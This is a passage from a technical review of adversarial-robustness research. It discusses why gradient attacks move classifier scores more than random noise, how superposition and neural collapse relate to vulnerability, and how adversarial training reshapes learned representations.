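They also argue that when a probe fails, the cause is not missing information. This is true only in a narrow sense. A list of the prompt's token IDs is also injective, yet a linear probe reading it would have little chance of separating true statements from false ones.

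### Different, but too close to use

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* calculates how large a disturbance an injective representation can withstand without merging prompts. If the closest two representations in a set of prompts are a distance m apart, moving each representation by less than m/2 cannot merge any of them. A disturbance of m/2 could merge the closest two by moving both to the midpoint between them.

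The study applied this rule to quantisation, which rounds a model's numbers to a few levels to save memory and time. Rounding 4,096 numbers to multiples of δ moves a representation by at most 64 · δ/2, so no prompts can merge if δ is below m/64. With 8 bits, or 256 levels, the study found no mergers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. With 4 bits, or 16 levels, 1,713 pairs of prompts merged, mostly in the deeper layers, where the condition failed. The largest number in each layer set the spacing of the levels, so a few outliers may have made the rounding coarser than necessary.

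Nikolaou and colleagues also used 4-bit rounding and found no mergers, but they rounded the weights, which produces a slightly different model whose representations are still finely graded. They report that quantisation more than doubled the smallest distances, though their figures for 4-bit weights show this in only one of three models. In the other two, the smallest distances rose by 54 and 79 per cent.

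Even without deliberate rounding, the representations of some prompts come very close together. Barbero and colleagues consider a sequence of n tokens and the same sequence with its last token repeated once more. They prove that the two final representations become arbitrarily close as n grows, if the token representations are bounded and information about position fades with distance.

This happens because attention takes a weighted average. Suppose each token is a single number and all tokens get equal weight. Adding a 1 to nine tokens that average 0.5 raises the average to 0.55. Adding it to 999 such tokens raises the average only to 0.5005. In bf16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the next number above 0.5 is about 0.504, so the computer would round 0.5005 to 0.5, the same average as without the extra token. The theorem requires both sequences to end in the same token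 because the residual stream carries the last token's embedding forward, which could keep the representations of sequences with different endings distinct.

Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. They asked it to count the ones in a string and compared its representations of strings that differed by a single one. At about 50 digits, the difference between the representations was close to the limit of the number format's precision. The difference shrank more slowly when the other digits varied, and in a copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the representations apart. If two strings with different numbers of ones round to the same representation, the model must give the same count for both, so at least one count is wrong.

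Barbero and colleagues also derived an upper bound on how sensitive the last representation can be to each token. The bound sums over all the paths by which attention can carry a token's information to the end. In a model with three layers and five tokens, the first token has 15 such paths and the last has only one. They use this to explain why Gemini 1.5 copied the first element of a long string more reliably than the last. This is only a bound, however, and heavy attention to the last token can make up for its having fewer paths.

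The searches and the theorem cover different kinds of prompt pairs, which may explain why they seem to conflict on long prompts. In GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between prompts' representations grew with prompt length at first and then levelled off. They sampled ordinary text and code, where two prompts usually differ in many places, whereas Barbero and colleagues chose pairs that differ by one repeated token. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* reports results consistent with both findings. As prompts grew longer, the distance between the closest prompts stayed fairly stable relative to the size of the representations, but the distance per differing token tended to fall for the pairs where it was smallest.

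### Why an attack moves a score farther than noise

The comparison of attack and noise by Goodfellow and colleagues extends to a linear readout with any weights w, which gives an input x the score w·x. An attack that matches the sign of every weight shifts the score by

ε · Σ |wᵢ|

Gaussian noise with standard deviation ε in each coordinate gives a random shift that averages zero. Its standard deviation is

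ε · √(Σ wᵢ²)

which is ε times the Euclidean length of w. The ratio of the two is Σ|wᵢ| / √(Σwᵢ²). It is 1 if a single weight does all the work, and √n if all n weights are equally large, which gave the figure of 388 for ResNet-18. If the weights are themselves Gaussian, their average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times their standard deviation, and the ratio is about √(2n/π). A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs, for which this comes to 44.

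The attack and the noise have nearly the same Euclidean length, about 55ε, so the difference in how far they shift the score comes entirely from their direction. To shift the score as far as an attack with a budget of 8/255, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.4 times the full range from black to white, which would make the picture unrecognizable. At its original size, a single draw of noise has less than a one in 10⁴⁰⁰ chance of shifting the score that far.

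In a deep network, the gradient of the score takes the place of w, and the calculation is approximate and holds only for small changes. The next section reports the gap that experimenters have measured in trained classifiers. The score can be a class score or the position of a representation along any direction, including the one a frozen probe reads.

An attack succeeds only if the shift exceeds the correct class's lead over the other classes, so the ratio alone cannot predict success. The ratio also does not explain why such small perturbations are so often enough. One proposed explanation is superposition.

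### Superposition and interference

Suppose that a representation h is a weighted sum of feature directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1, and that aᵢ is the strength of feature i. To read feature j, one takes the dot product with its direction. Stevinson and colleagues write the result as

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ·vᵢ)

The first term is the feature's true strength. The sum is interference from all the other features whose directions overlap with that of j. If the directions were at right angles, every dot product in the sum would be zero.

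A layer with 100 dimensions might represent 101 features by giving the first 100 one axis each and the last the direction (0.1, 0.1, …, 0.1), which overlaps by 0.1 with each of the others. When an input activates one of the first 100 features at full strength, the last feature reads 0.1 even though it is absent. The network can easily filter out a reading that small, for instance by subtracting a threshold. But if an attacker activates all of the first 100 features at a strength of 0.1 each, the last feature reads 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as if it were fully present. Ordinary inputs rarely cause this because they activate only a few features at a time.

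*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples. The study trained small networks to compress features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them, then attacked the networks with input changes of up to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The paper also predicted that robust networks would perform worse because they would have to represent fewer features.

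Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments to networks that had 20 dimensions in which to represent 100 features. They controlled superposition by varying how often each feature was present in the data. When features were rarer, the networks represented more of them and became more vulnerable to attack, although vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

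They also tested the reverse, whether adversarial training reduces superposition. It reduced the number of features per dimension, and in the pair of networks they examined closely, average interference was about twice as high in the one trained without it. Robust networks often withstood attacks better than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

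### The bottleneck experiments

Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which the correct answer is known even after an attack. Each input belongs to one of k classes and gives a certain amount of evidence for that class. The correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. A linear network first compresses the input x to m dimensions, with m smaller than k, and then computes a score for each class:

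h = Wₑx,  z = W_d h

The bottleneck forces the class directions to overlap, but the networks still reach more than 95 per cent accuracy.

Their Proposition 1 gives the change of a fixed Euclidean length that most increases the lead of class k over class j. If w_k and w_j are the rows of W_d that score the two classes, it is

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

Each input number therefore changes in proportion to the overlap between its direction and w_k − w_j. For example, if class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1), the best attack from class 1 to class 2 pushes along (−1, 1). If class 3 lies along (0.71, 0.71), its overlap with the push is zero, and the attack does not change the evidence for it. If class 3 lies along (0.71, −0.71), the overlap is −1.41, and the attack also lowers the evidence for class 3.

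The attacks PGD found closely matched this prediction. Their average cosine similarity with it was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random directions.

Attacks also transferred between networks whose class directions were arranged similarly. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random seeds on 7 classes in 2 dimensions, and tried attacks made for one network on another. When the inputs were independent of each other, each network arranged its classes differently and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When classes were active in linked pairs, 33 per cent transferred. When the classes were ordered in a circle and neighbouring classes tended to be active together, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way and 98 per cent transferred. The formula explains this,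 because rotating all of a network's directions together leaves δ unchanged.

### Which results implicate superposition

The match between PGD and Proposition 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the proposition holds for any linear network, whether or not its features overlap. Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j) is the gradient of one class's lead over another, and in a linear network this gradient is the same at every input. PGD follows gradients, so it should find roughly this direction even in a network with no superposition. In a further test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest and found that attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs. The formula guarantees this result too, so the test shows which direction attacks take but not why they succeed.

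The experiments that vary the amount of superposition are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it gave each class its own perpendicular direction. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer. Stevinson and colleagues then fixed the number of dimensions and added classes. The table gives the percentage of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack.

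| Size of bottleneck | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, because there are more of them to confuse, but this can't be the whole explanation. Accuracy under attack was 87.2 per cent with ten classes in five dimensions, but 11.1 per cent with only eight classes in two dimensions. The scores at one class per dimension were below 100 per cent, perhaps because the networks misclassified some inputs even before the attack.

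The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches, and inserted a bottleneck just before the final class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how far it pushed towards each class and compared this with the overlaps between the class directions. They excluded the original and target classes, whose scores an attack changes by design. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between these pushes and overlaps was 0.89 with a 2-dimensional bottleneck and 0.16 with a 10-dimensional one. An attack that made a network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". Networks without an inserted bottleneck behaved similarly when stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reduced the number of effective dimensions in their representations.

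However, widening the bottleneck barely protected these classifiers from attack. As it grew from 2 to 10 dimensions, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack only rose from 11.5 to 13.8 per cent. Accuracy without an attack rose from 57.6 to 89.1 per cent, so the share of correct answers that survived the attack fell from about 20 to 15 per cent. Stevinson and colleagues present these figures as evidence that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity, since the wider bottleneck did improve accuracy on blurred or noisy images. But the figures also suggest that overlap in the last layer affects the form an attack takes much more than how often it succeeds. Superposition in earlier layers might still cause the vulnerability, but the experiment did not vary it.

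Gorton and Lewis also had to use indirect evidence for real networks. They trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 models with different amounts of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The autoencoders reproduced the more robust models' representations with less error. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, but adversarial training could have made the representations simpler in some other way. PGD also raised the number of active dictionary directions in the last stage from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many features at once, but FGSM raised it only to 128.

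Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. The synthetic experiments support the claim of sufficiency. Gorton and Lewis think superposition could be the main cause, but say their evidence can't show how much of the vulnerability it explains.

### Vulnerability from the data

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that images contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the correct label but that a tiny change can reverse. Because these features improve accuracy, a network trained only for accuracy tends to use them. On this account, an attack on a picture of a dog adds a faint pattern typical of cats, and the network correctly detects it.

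Their main experiment is hard to explain if adversarial examples are merely one network's mistakes. They perturbed images to make a network assign them to a wrong class, labelled them with that class, and trained a new network on them. A picture that looks like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". The new network still classified unaltered images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that help identify real cats. This account also explains why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns.

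Gorton and Lewis reply that the perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful features, and that a new network could also learn from these combinations. They do not test this, and it would presumably work only if the new network had interference similar to the first network's. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust or brittle, depending on how its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the class.

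The two explanations are compatible. Every input in the synthetic task is genuine evidence for its own class, so the vulnerability there does not require brittle patterns in the data. Such patterns could still keep a photograph classifier vulnerable when its class directions hardly overlap, which would fit the results from the widest bottleneck.

A third account concerns the distances between classes. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, trained networks one layer at a time and kept the ratio of between-class to within-class distances near a chosen value. On handwritten digits and greyscale CIFAR-10, these networks lost accuracy more slowly under FGSM and Gaussian noise than a conventionally trained network. Since FGSM is a weaker attack than PGD, the result may overstate the networks' robustness.

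To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change the amount of superposition throughout a real network while keeping its training data the same. According to Gorton and Lewis, there is no way to do this yet.

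## Image classifiers under random noise and under attack

By the previous section's calculation, an attack should shift a linear score on a CIFAR-10 photograph about 44 times as far as random noise of the same length. Su and colleagues found a similar contrast in trained classifiers. When they added random noise to training images, the representations in the penultimate layer hardly changed. When they attacked the same images with perturbations of comparable size, accuracy fell to zero. They measured changes in the representations by how much they disturbed neural collapse, the regular arrangement that classifiers approach late in training.

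### The four parts of neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training classifiers after they had stopped making mistakes on the training images. On seven datasets and with three families of network, the representations in the penultimate layer moved towards the same arrangement, which has four properties:

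- NC1: The representations of each class gather at a single point, the class centre.
- NC2: Measured from the average of all the centres, the centres are equally long, and every pair forms the same angle, the widest that all pairs can share. This shape is called a simplex.
- NC3: The final layer's weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's centre.
- NC4: The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest centre.

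The angle in NC2 depends only on the number of classes, C. Let each centre have length 1, and let k be the cosine of the angle between any two. Since the centres' average is zero, their sum is also zero, and the squared length of that sum is

C + C(C − 1)k = 0

which gives k = −1/(C − 1). Three centres form a triangle, with 120 degrees between each pair. For ten classes, k is −1/9 and the angle is about 96.4 degrees. For 100 classes, it is 90.6 degrees.

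Papyan and colleagues track NC1 with the ratio

tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / C

where Σ_W is the covariance of the representations around their own class centres, Σ_B is the covariance of the centres around their average, ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. The ratio compares the spread within classes to the spread between them, and it is zero when every class has shrunk to a point.

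Papyan and colleagues also argued that neural collapse makes networks more robust. They took 100 test images per network and used an attack called DeepFool to look for the smallest change that altered each prediction. The length of this change, as a share of the image's length, grew as training continued after the network had stopped making errors on its training images. The average gain across the 21 combinations of dataset and network was 0.245, but the median was only 0.025, so a few combinations account for most of the average. The gain might also come from some effect of longer training other than neural collapse. A network that has become harder to fool may still misclassify every image when an attack can make changes of the size normally allowed in tests.

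### What noise and attack do to the arrangement

Su and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, VGG11 and a variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. They trained for 400 passes through the data, continuing well after the networks stopped making errors on the training images, and repeated each experiment three times. They attacked the networks using ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. For comparison, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to every colour value. Measured by Euclidean length, this noise is typically as large as the largest change the attack could make.

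The noise weakened the arrangement so little that the authors left the noise curves out of their charts for ordinary networks. The attack removed the arrangement, and attacked images grouped by their true labels showed neither tight clusters nor equal angles. The damage grew steadily as the authors raised the attack's budget from 2/255 to 8/255. They reached the same conclusions on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten categories.

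These measurements come from training images. On test images, an ordinary network's representations do not fully collapse even when undisturbed, as Hui and colleagues reported in 2022 and Su and colleagues confirmed. An attack on a new photograph therefore starts from representations that are less tightly clustered than those measured here.

### Relocation within a surviving frame

Su and colleagues then grouped the attacked images by the label the network gave them, and much of the order returned. The average representation of images the network mistook for cats pointed in nearly the same direction as the centre for real cats. The paper compares a deviation of 0.2 radians, or 11.4 degrees, with the 96.4 degrees between the centres of different classes. The lengths of these averages varied, however. Su and colleagues call the movement of attacked images from one class's cluster to another's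 "cluster leaping".

The same points can look disordered when grouped by their true labels. Suppose three classes have centres 120 degrees apart, and an attack sends half of each class to one of the other centres and half to the other. Every point still sits exactly on one of the three original centres. But the average for each true class now lies halfway between two centres, far from its points, and the NC1 ratio rises from 0 to 2. If the attack favours some destinations over others, the angles between the true-class averages also change. In the experiments, the attacked images were unevenly distributed among the predicted labels.

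The centres and the final layer's weights are properties of the trained network, and changing an input does not alter them. The attack moves points from one part of this fixed frame to another. It did not have to work out that way, because the attack only raises the loss for the true label, and it could have done so by pushing points into the empty space between clusters. The gradient of the loss with respect to the representation h suggests why it doesn't:

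∇ₕ L = Σⱼ pⱼ wⱼ − w_y

Here wⱼ is the final layer's weight vector for class j, pⱼ is the network's probability for that class, and y is the true label. Once a wrong class k has most of the probability, the gradient is close to w_k − w_y. By NC3, these weights point along the class centres, so a point that starts at the centre of class y and follows this gradient moves straight toward the centre of class k. The formula doesn't make it stop there, which would fit the varying lengths. This explanation is only approximate, because the attacker changes pixels and can move the representation only in ways that the earlier layers allow.

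Su and colleagues also ran targeted attacks that pushed each class towards the next one in a fixed cycle, so that the attacked images would be spread evenly across the target classes. Every attack succeeded. The centres of the attacked classes were again separated by equal angles, as wide as possible, and pointed in nearly the same directions as the clean centres of the target classes. Their lengths still differed on CIFAR-10, and the attacked points were less tightly clustered around their centres than clean points were.

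The final layer fails completely under these attacks, but it is less clear whether a retrained readout could recover the true classes. In the cyclic attack, moving each prediction back one step would recover every true label, but only because the attacker followed a known rule. Under the untargeted attack, images from several classes can end up at the same centre. Small differences within the cluster might still reveal each image's true class, but Su and colleagues did not train new probes to test this.

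### Early layers keep more of the true class

Su and colleagues also measured how images cluster at successive layers. For clean images, the spread within classes falls steadily from layer to layer relative to the spread between classes. In the early layers of an ordinary network, attacked images are about as clustered by true label as clean ones. In later layers, only the clean images continue to cluster more tightly.

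One experiment used a simple classifier at each layer, which assigned an image to the class with the nearest centre at that layer. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers from early layers were right about 40 per cent of the time on attacked images, for both training and test images. Guessing would give 10 per cent, and the full network scored about zero. Much of the information about the true class therefore survives in the early layers, even though later layers turn the same signals into a wrong answer.

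The 40 per cent figure may overstate how robust the early layers are. The attacker targeted the network's final output, and attacking the early classifier directly would probably lower its accuracy. The early centres of ordinary networks did better than those of adversarially trained ones, but Su and colleagues caution that the two figures are not directly comparable because each network faced attacks made specifically for it.

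### Attacks aimed at a hidden layer

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, had already attacked representations directly. They chose a source image, such as a car, and a guide image, such as a dog. They then searched for an image I that looks like the source but has nearly the same representation as the guide at a chosen layer:

minimise ‖φ(I) − φ(guide)‖²  subject to  ‖I − source‖∞ < δ

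where φ gives the representation at that layer. The class label plays no part in the search. They usually set δ to 10 out of 255, slightly more than the budget of 8 in the later experiments.

Their main network was CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, and they most often targeted its last hidden layer, which produces 4,096 numbers. In a test on 100 random pairs, the network gave the altered image the guide's label in 95 per cent of cases and never gave it the source's. In 71 per cent of cases, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in the training data.

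In the network's representation, an altered car was often closer to the dog than the dog's nearest neighbour of its own class was. This is a stronger result than a wrong label, because a new readout that sorted real dogs correctly would probably still label the car a dog. Sabour and colleagues also found that the altered images' representations were not unusual compared with those of natural images near the guide. Attacks that aimed only at the label produced less natural representations, which agrees with the uneven lengths that Su and colleagues later measured.

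The table shows the distance between the altered image's representation and the guide's, as a fraction of the distance between the source's and the guide's. A value of 0 would mean that the altered image and the guide had identical representations. The random networks had orthonormal weights and were untrained.

| Layer and network | δ = 5 | δ = 10 | δ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolutional layer, trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
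| Second convolutional layer, random | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Last hidden layer, trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Last hidden layer, random | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Early layers were much harder to manipulate than late ones, even when the attack targeted the early layers. This supports the view that early layers are more stable, and it avoids the weakness of the nearest-centre experiment. At the last hidden layer, the random networks were almost as easy to manipulate as the trained ones, so part of the vulnerability seems to come from the network's design rather than its training.

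Sabour and colleagues also tested Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too much like linear functions. They replaced the network with its best linear approximation around the source image and repeated the search. The distance between the altered image's representation and the target's never fell below about 80 per cent of its original value. Approximate linearity may explain how an attack moves an image across a nearby decision boundary, but not how it gives one image the representation of another.

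The method was less reliable on handwritten digits and low-resolution photographs. Some of these images required a δ so large that traces of the guide became visible. Matching another image's representation is therefore harder than changing an image's label, since PGD changed the label of every small CIFAR photograph at a budget of 8/255.

### Networks trained to resist attack

Su and colleagues found that standard adversarial training, in which the network learns only from attacked images, produced neural collapse in both the clean and the attacked versions of the training images. The class centres of each version formed a simplex, and by the end of training the angle between corresponding centres was close to zero, so the two simplices nearly coincided. The attacked images remained more spread out around their centres than the clean ones. Because the network also satisfied NC4, one could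 replace its final layer with a nearest-centre rule and keep the network's resistance to attack.

The angle between the two simplices was small at the start of training, before the network had formed clear clusters. It grew as accuracy on clean images improved and attacks began to succeed, then shrank as the network learned to resist the attacks.

TRADES, a method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, also produces robust networks but trains them on a different loss:

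loss on the clean image + β · KL(clean prediction, attacked prediction)

Su and colleagues gave the KL divergence, which is zero when the two predictions agree, a weight β of 6. Both parts of the loss fell towards zero, but no simplex formed for clean or attacked images. The measures of collapse remained about ten times as large as under standard adversarial training. They conclude that a network can classify robustly without neural collapse.

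On test images, the robust networks classified fewer than 40 per cent of attacked images correctly, and the attacked representations formed no simplex under either method. Late in standard adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images rose while the centres moved further from a simplex. This is further evidence that, on new data, higher accuracy under attack does not come with a closer fit to the simplex.

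These networks are also small by current standards. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports on robust ImageNet classifiers with 23 to 104 million parameters. Eleven of them were 38.8 to 53.6 per cent accurate under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at a budget of 4/255. The CIFAR results do not show whether the representations of such classifiers form coinciding simplices, as under standard adversarial training, or no simplices, as under TRADES.

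### A tidy arrangement does not guarantee robustness

Neural collapse is neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. The TRADES networks were robust without it, while the ordinary networks showed nearly perfect collapse on clean training images and still misclassified every attacked one.

Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, tested a related idea by adding a training penalty that draws each class's representations together relative to the distances between classes. On 100 ImageNet categories, the penalty reduced the ratio of within-class to between-class scatter from about 4.0 to 1.6, averaged over several layers. Accuracy on clean images rose by 1.9 percentage points, but under AutoAttack at 8/255 each trained network classified at most one of 5,000 images correctly. The experiment shows only that moderate tightening did not help, because a ratio of 1.6 is still far from full collapse.

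Alqithami also proved that measurements on clean inputs cannot guarantee any minimum level of robustness. The proof uses four examples in a square, two of one class at horizontal position 1/4 and two of the other at 3/4. A simplified version of the network gives horizontal position u a score of 2 − 4u and chooses the first class if the score is positive. The examples at 1/4 score 1, those at 3/4 score −1, and all four lie 1/4 from the boundary at 1/2.

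One then adds a narrow downward spike of height 2 just to the right of 1/4, and an upward one just to the right of 3/4. Both spikes are zero at the examples, so every clean representation and score stays the same. But moving an example to the tip of the spike beside it reverses the prediction, and the spike can be arbitrarily narrow. A guarantee of robustness must therefore also limit how quickly the network's output can change around each input, and the class centres contain no information about that. The proof does not show that real training produces such spikes.

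Some researchers suspect that neural collapse helps attackers. *FG-UAP* (2022) uses it to explain universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on most images. The paper argues that if all images of a class have nearly the same representation, a pattern that displaces one should displace the others. This does not strictly follow, because the same pixel change can affect the representations of two images differently even if they start out identical, as the spikes illustrate. *CCAR* (2026) argues that a simplex spreads information across all dimensions, and proposes a block-diagonal arrangement that leaves some regions nearly inactive to absorb perturbations.

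### Features shrink on many unfamiliar images

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that representations also often shrink in length when images are unlike the training data. They rotated handwritten digits, added increasing amounts of noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, and tested ImageNet classifiers on sketches and artistic renditions. At each layer, they measured the size of the signal that the weights pass on, relative to its size for familiar images. In the later layers, this signal shrank as the images became less familiar.

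Their explanation is that training tunes each layer's weights to the few directions along which familiar representations vary. Suppose a layer responds only to the first of two coordinates. A familiar input at (3, 1) passes on a signal of 3, but an unfamiliar input of the same length at (1, 3) passes on only 1. This loss compounds over many layers. They confirmed that a smaller share of each unfamiliar representation lay along the directions the weights respond to most strongly. They also proved a version of the effect for simplified deep networks, in which training drives each layer's weights towards a single direction.

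When the input produces little signal, the output depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the biases alone produced nearly the best prediction possible without seeing the image, which for CIFAR-10 is a probability of 10 per cent for each class. Predictions for unfamiliar images therefore tend to become alike and less confident. The classes may still be separable in the shrunken representations, since Kang and colleagues measured signal sizes and outputs but did not train new probes on those representations.

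The effect can make a system more cautious. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right CIFAR-10 class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the network couldn't see the image, its best predictions would be −3.5 for naming any class, because one guess in ten would be right, and 0 for abstaining. As the researchers added noise to the images, the network's predictions approached these values, and the system abstained more often.

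They also found exceptions. Impulse noise enlarged the features of a network that estimated age from photographs of faces, though blurring shrank them. The noise also raised the estimated ages, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. On handwritten digits, FGSM attacks enlarged the features at every layer and moved the predictions further from the cautious default than they were for ordinary digits. A safeguard that looks for small features would therefore have missed these attacks.

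## Whether adversarial training preserves structure

An adversarially trained network could resist attacks by keeping the representation of each attacked image close to that of the clean one. Alternatively, the representation could move a long way but stay on the correct side of the class boundaries. Accuracy under attack does not distinguish these cases, so researchers have measured the representations directly.

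### Clean and attacked images in the same network

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, measured the similarity (CKA) at every layer between representations of clean images and the same images under attack. They used CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255 and two ImageNet subsets with a budget of 4/255. In ordinary networks, similarity was high in the early layers (up to a third of the network on the ImageNet subsets) and fell almost to zero by the last layer. In adversarially trained networks, clean and attacked images had similar representations throughout.

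The low CKA scores do not by themselves show that the classes became inseparable, because CKA can fall to nearly zero when a whole class shifts harmlessly. High scores do not guarantee correct answers either. The robust CIFAR-10 network classified 87.6 per cent of clean test images correctly but only 44.2 per cent of attacked ones.

Adversarial training also changed how the networks represented clean images. CKA between robust and ordinary networks of the same design was low. In ordinary networks, layers resembled nearby layers but not distant ones, whereas in robust networks even distant layers were alike. This similarity grew with the perturbation budget used in training, and narrowing the network had a similar effect. Cianfarani and colleagues infer that a larger budget uses up more of the network's capacity. Adversarial training therefore stabilises a different structure from the one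 ordinary training produces.

Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, obtained similar results for contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give two altered versions of one picture similar representations and different pictures different ones. Attacked and clean representations again diverged towards the end of ordinary networks and stayed similar in adversarially trained ones. Among the adversarially trained networks, the contrastive one still showed a dip in similarity in its middle layers and was less robust than those trained with labels. A further round of adversarial training, with labels, reduced the dip and made the network more robust.

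Ghofrani and colleagues conclude that making a network's representations of clean and attacked inputs more similar improves robustness. However, their experiments changed the training method, which affected both similarity and robustness, so the results do not show that one caused the other.

### When accuracy and geometry seem to disagree

Ismalej and colleagues reported that the defence with the best accuracy had the least stable representations. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Three networks had no defence. The other 45 trained on one of three attacks at one of five budgets, with three random seeds for each combination. One attack was FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradient g. The other two add a multiple of g itself to the image:

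- ℓ2: ε · g / ‖g‖₂
- "ℓ∞": ε · g / max |gᵢ|

For each defence, the researchers subtracted accuracy under the attack used in training from accuracy on clean images. The networks trained on the ℓ∞ attack had the smallest gap, but their representations moved farthest on average across the three attacks. At the three highest budgets, their normalised displacement was 0.095, 0.153 and 0.233, and their neighbour recovery was 77, 55 and 30 per cent, the lowest of any defence. The FGSM-trained networks' representations moved least and had the highest recovery.

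Most of this disagreement arises because the accuracy tests were not equally hard. The ℓ∞ attack moves only the pixel with the largest gradient by the full ε, so it is much weaker than FGSM at the same nominal budget. At 8/255, undefended networks lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy under FGSM but only 5.5 under the ℓ∞ attack. The next table shows the accuracy loss at the second-highest budget (16/255 for FGSM and ℓ∞, and a Euclidean length of 1 for ℓ2).

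| Attack used in training | Points lost under FGSM | Points lost under ℓ2 | Points lost under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 46.4 | 12.7 |
| FGSM | 18.6 | 23.9 | 4.1 |
| ℓ2 | 23.1 | 22.0 | 5.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 37.8 | 32.0 | 8.9 |

ℓ∞ training did worse than the other two defences under every attack, including its own. Its average accuracy loss over the three attacks was 26.2 points, compared with 16.7 for ℓ2 training and 15.5 for FGSM training. When every network faces the same attacks, accuracy loss and geometric displacement rank the defences in the same order, and they also agree at the budgets directly above and below. Grading each defence only on its own attack, which means comparing 18.6, 22.0 and 8.9, makes ℓ∞ training look best.

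They also agree when each network faces only the attack it was trained on. At 16/255, displacement in the raw 64-dimensional representations was 0.072 for the ℓ∞-trained networks under the ℓ∞ attack and 0.145 for the FGSM-trained networks under FGSM. By this standard, ℓ∞ training also preserved geometry better than FGSM training.

ℓ∞ training was weak because the ℓ∞ attack moved images less far than the ℓ2 attack, which is the only difference between the two. At this budget, the ℓ2 changes had an average Euclidean length of 0.76, more than twice that of the ℓ∞ changes. Training on the ℓ∞ attack was therefore roughly like training on the ℓ2 attack with less than half the budget. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that equal values of ε gave tests of unequal difficulty. They present geometric measures as a remedy because these can compare every network under every attack, but accuracy can too.

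The three-dimensional projection used for the main figures lowers neighbour recovery, and it also reversed one ranking. Under the ℓ2 attack at the highest budget, the squared MMD between clean and attacked images was 0.0140 for ℓ∞ training and 0.0076 for FGSM training in the projection, but 0.0065 and 0.0089 respectively in the raw representations. Under the FGSM attack, however, ℓ∞ training ranked last in the raw representations.

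Some findings do not depend on unequal tests. In all 45 combinations of defence, attack and budget, the defended networks' representations moved no farther in the projection than those of undefended networks. The size of the benefit also differed between accuracy and displacement. Under FGSM at 32/255, ℓ∞ training reduced the accuracy loss from 85.6 to 72.1 points, about a quarter of the reduction from FGSM training, but it reduced displacement from 0.414 to 0.300, over half of FGSM training's reduction. This can happen because accuracy depends only on whether a point crosses a boundary, so an image that moves less but still crosses counts as a failure.

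All the attacks in the study take a single step, which may make the defences look stronger than they are. At the highest budget, the FGSM-trained networks lost 32.6 points of accuracy under FGSM but 47.0 under the ℓ2 attack, even though the ℓ2 changes were only a little over half as long. PGD, which takes many steps, might well have reduced their accuracy further.

### Do robust networks resemble one another?

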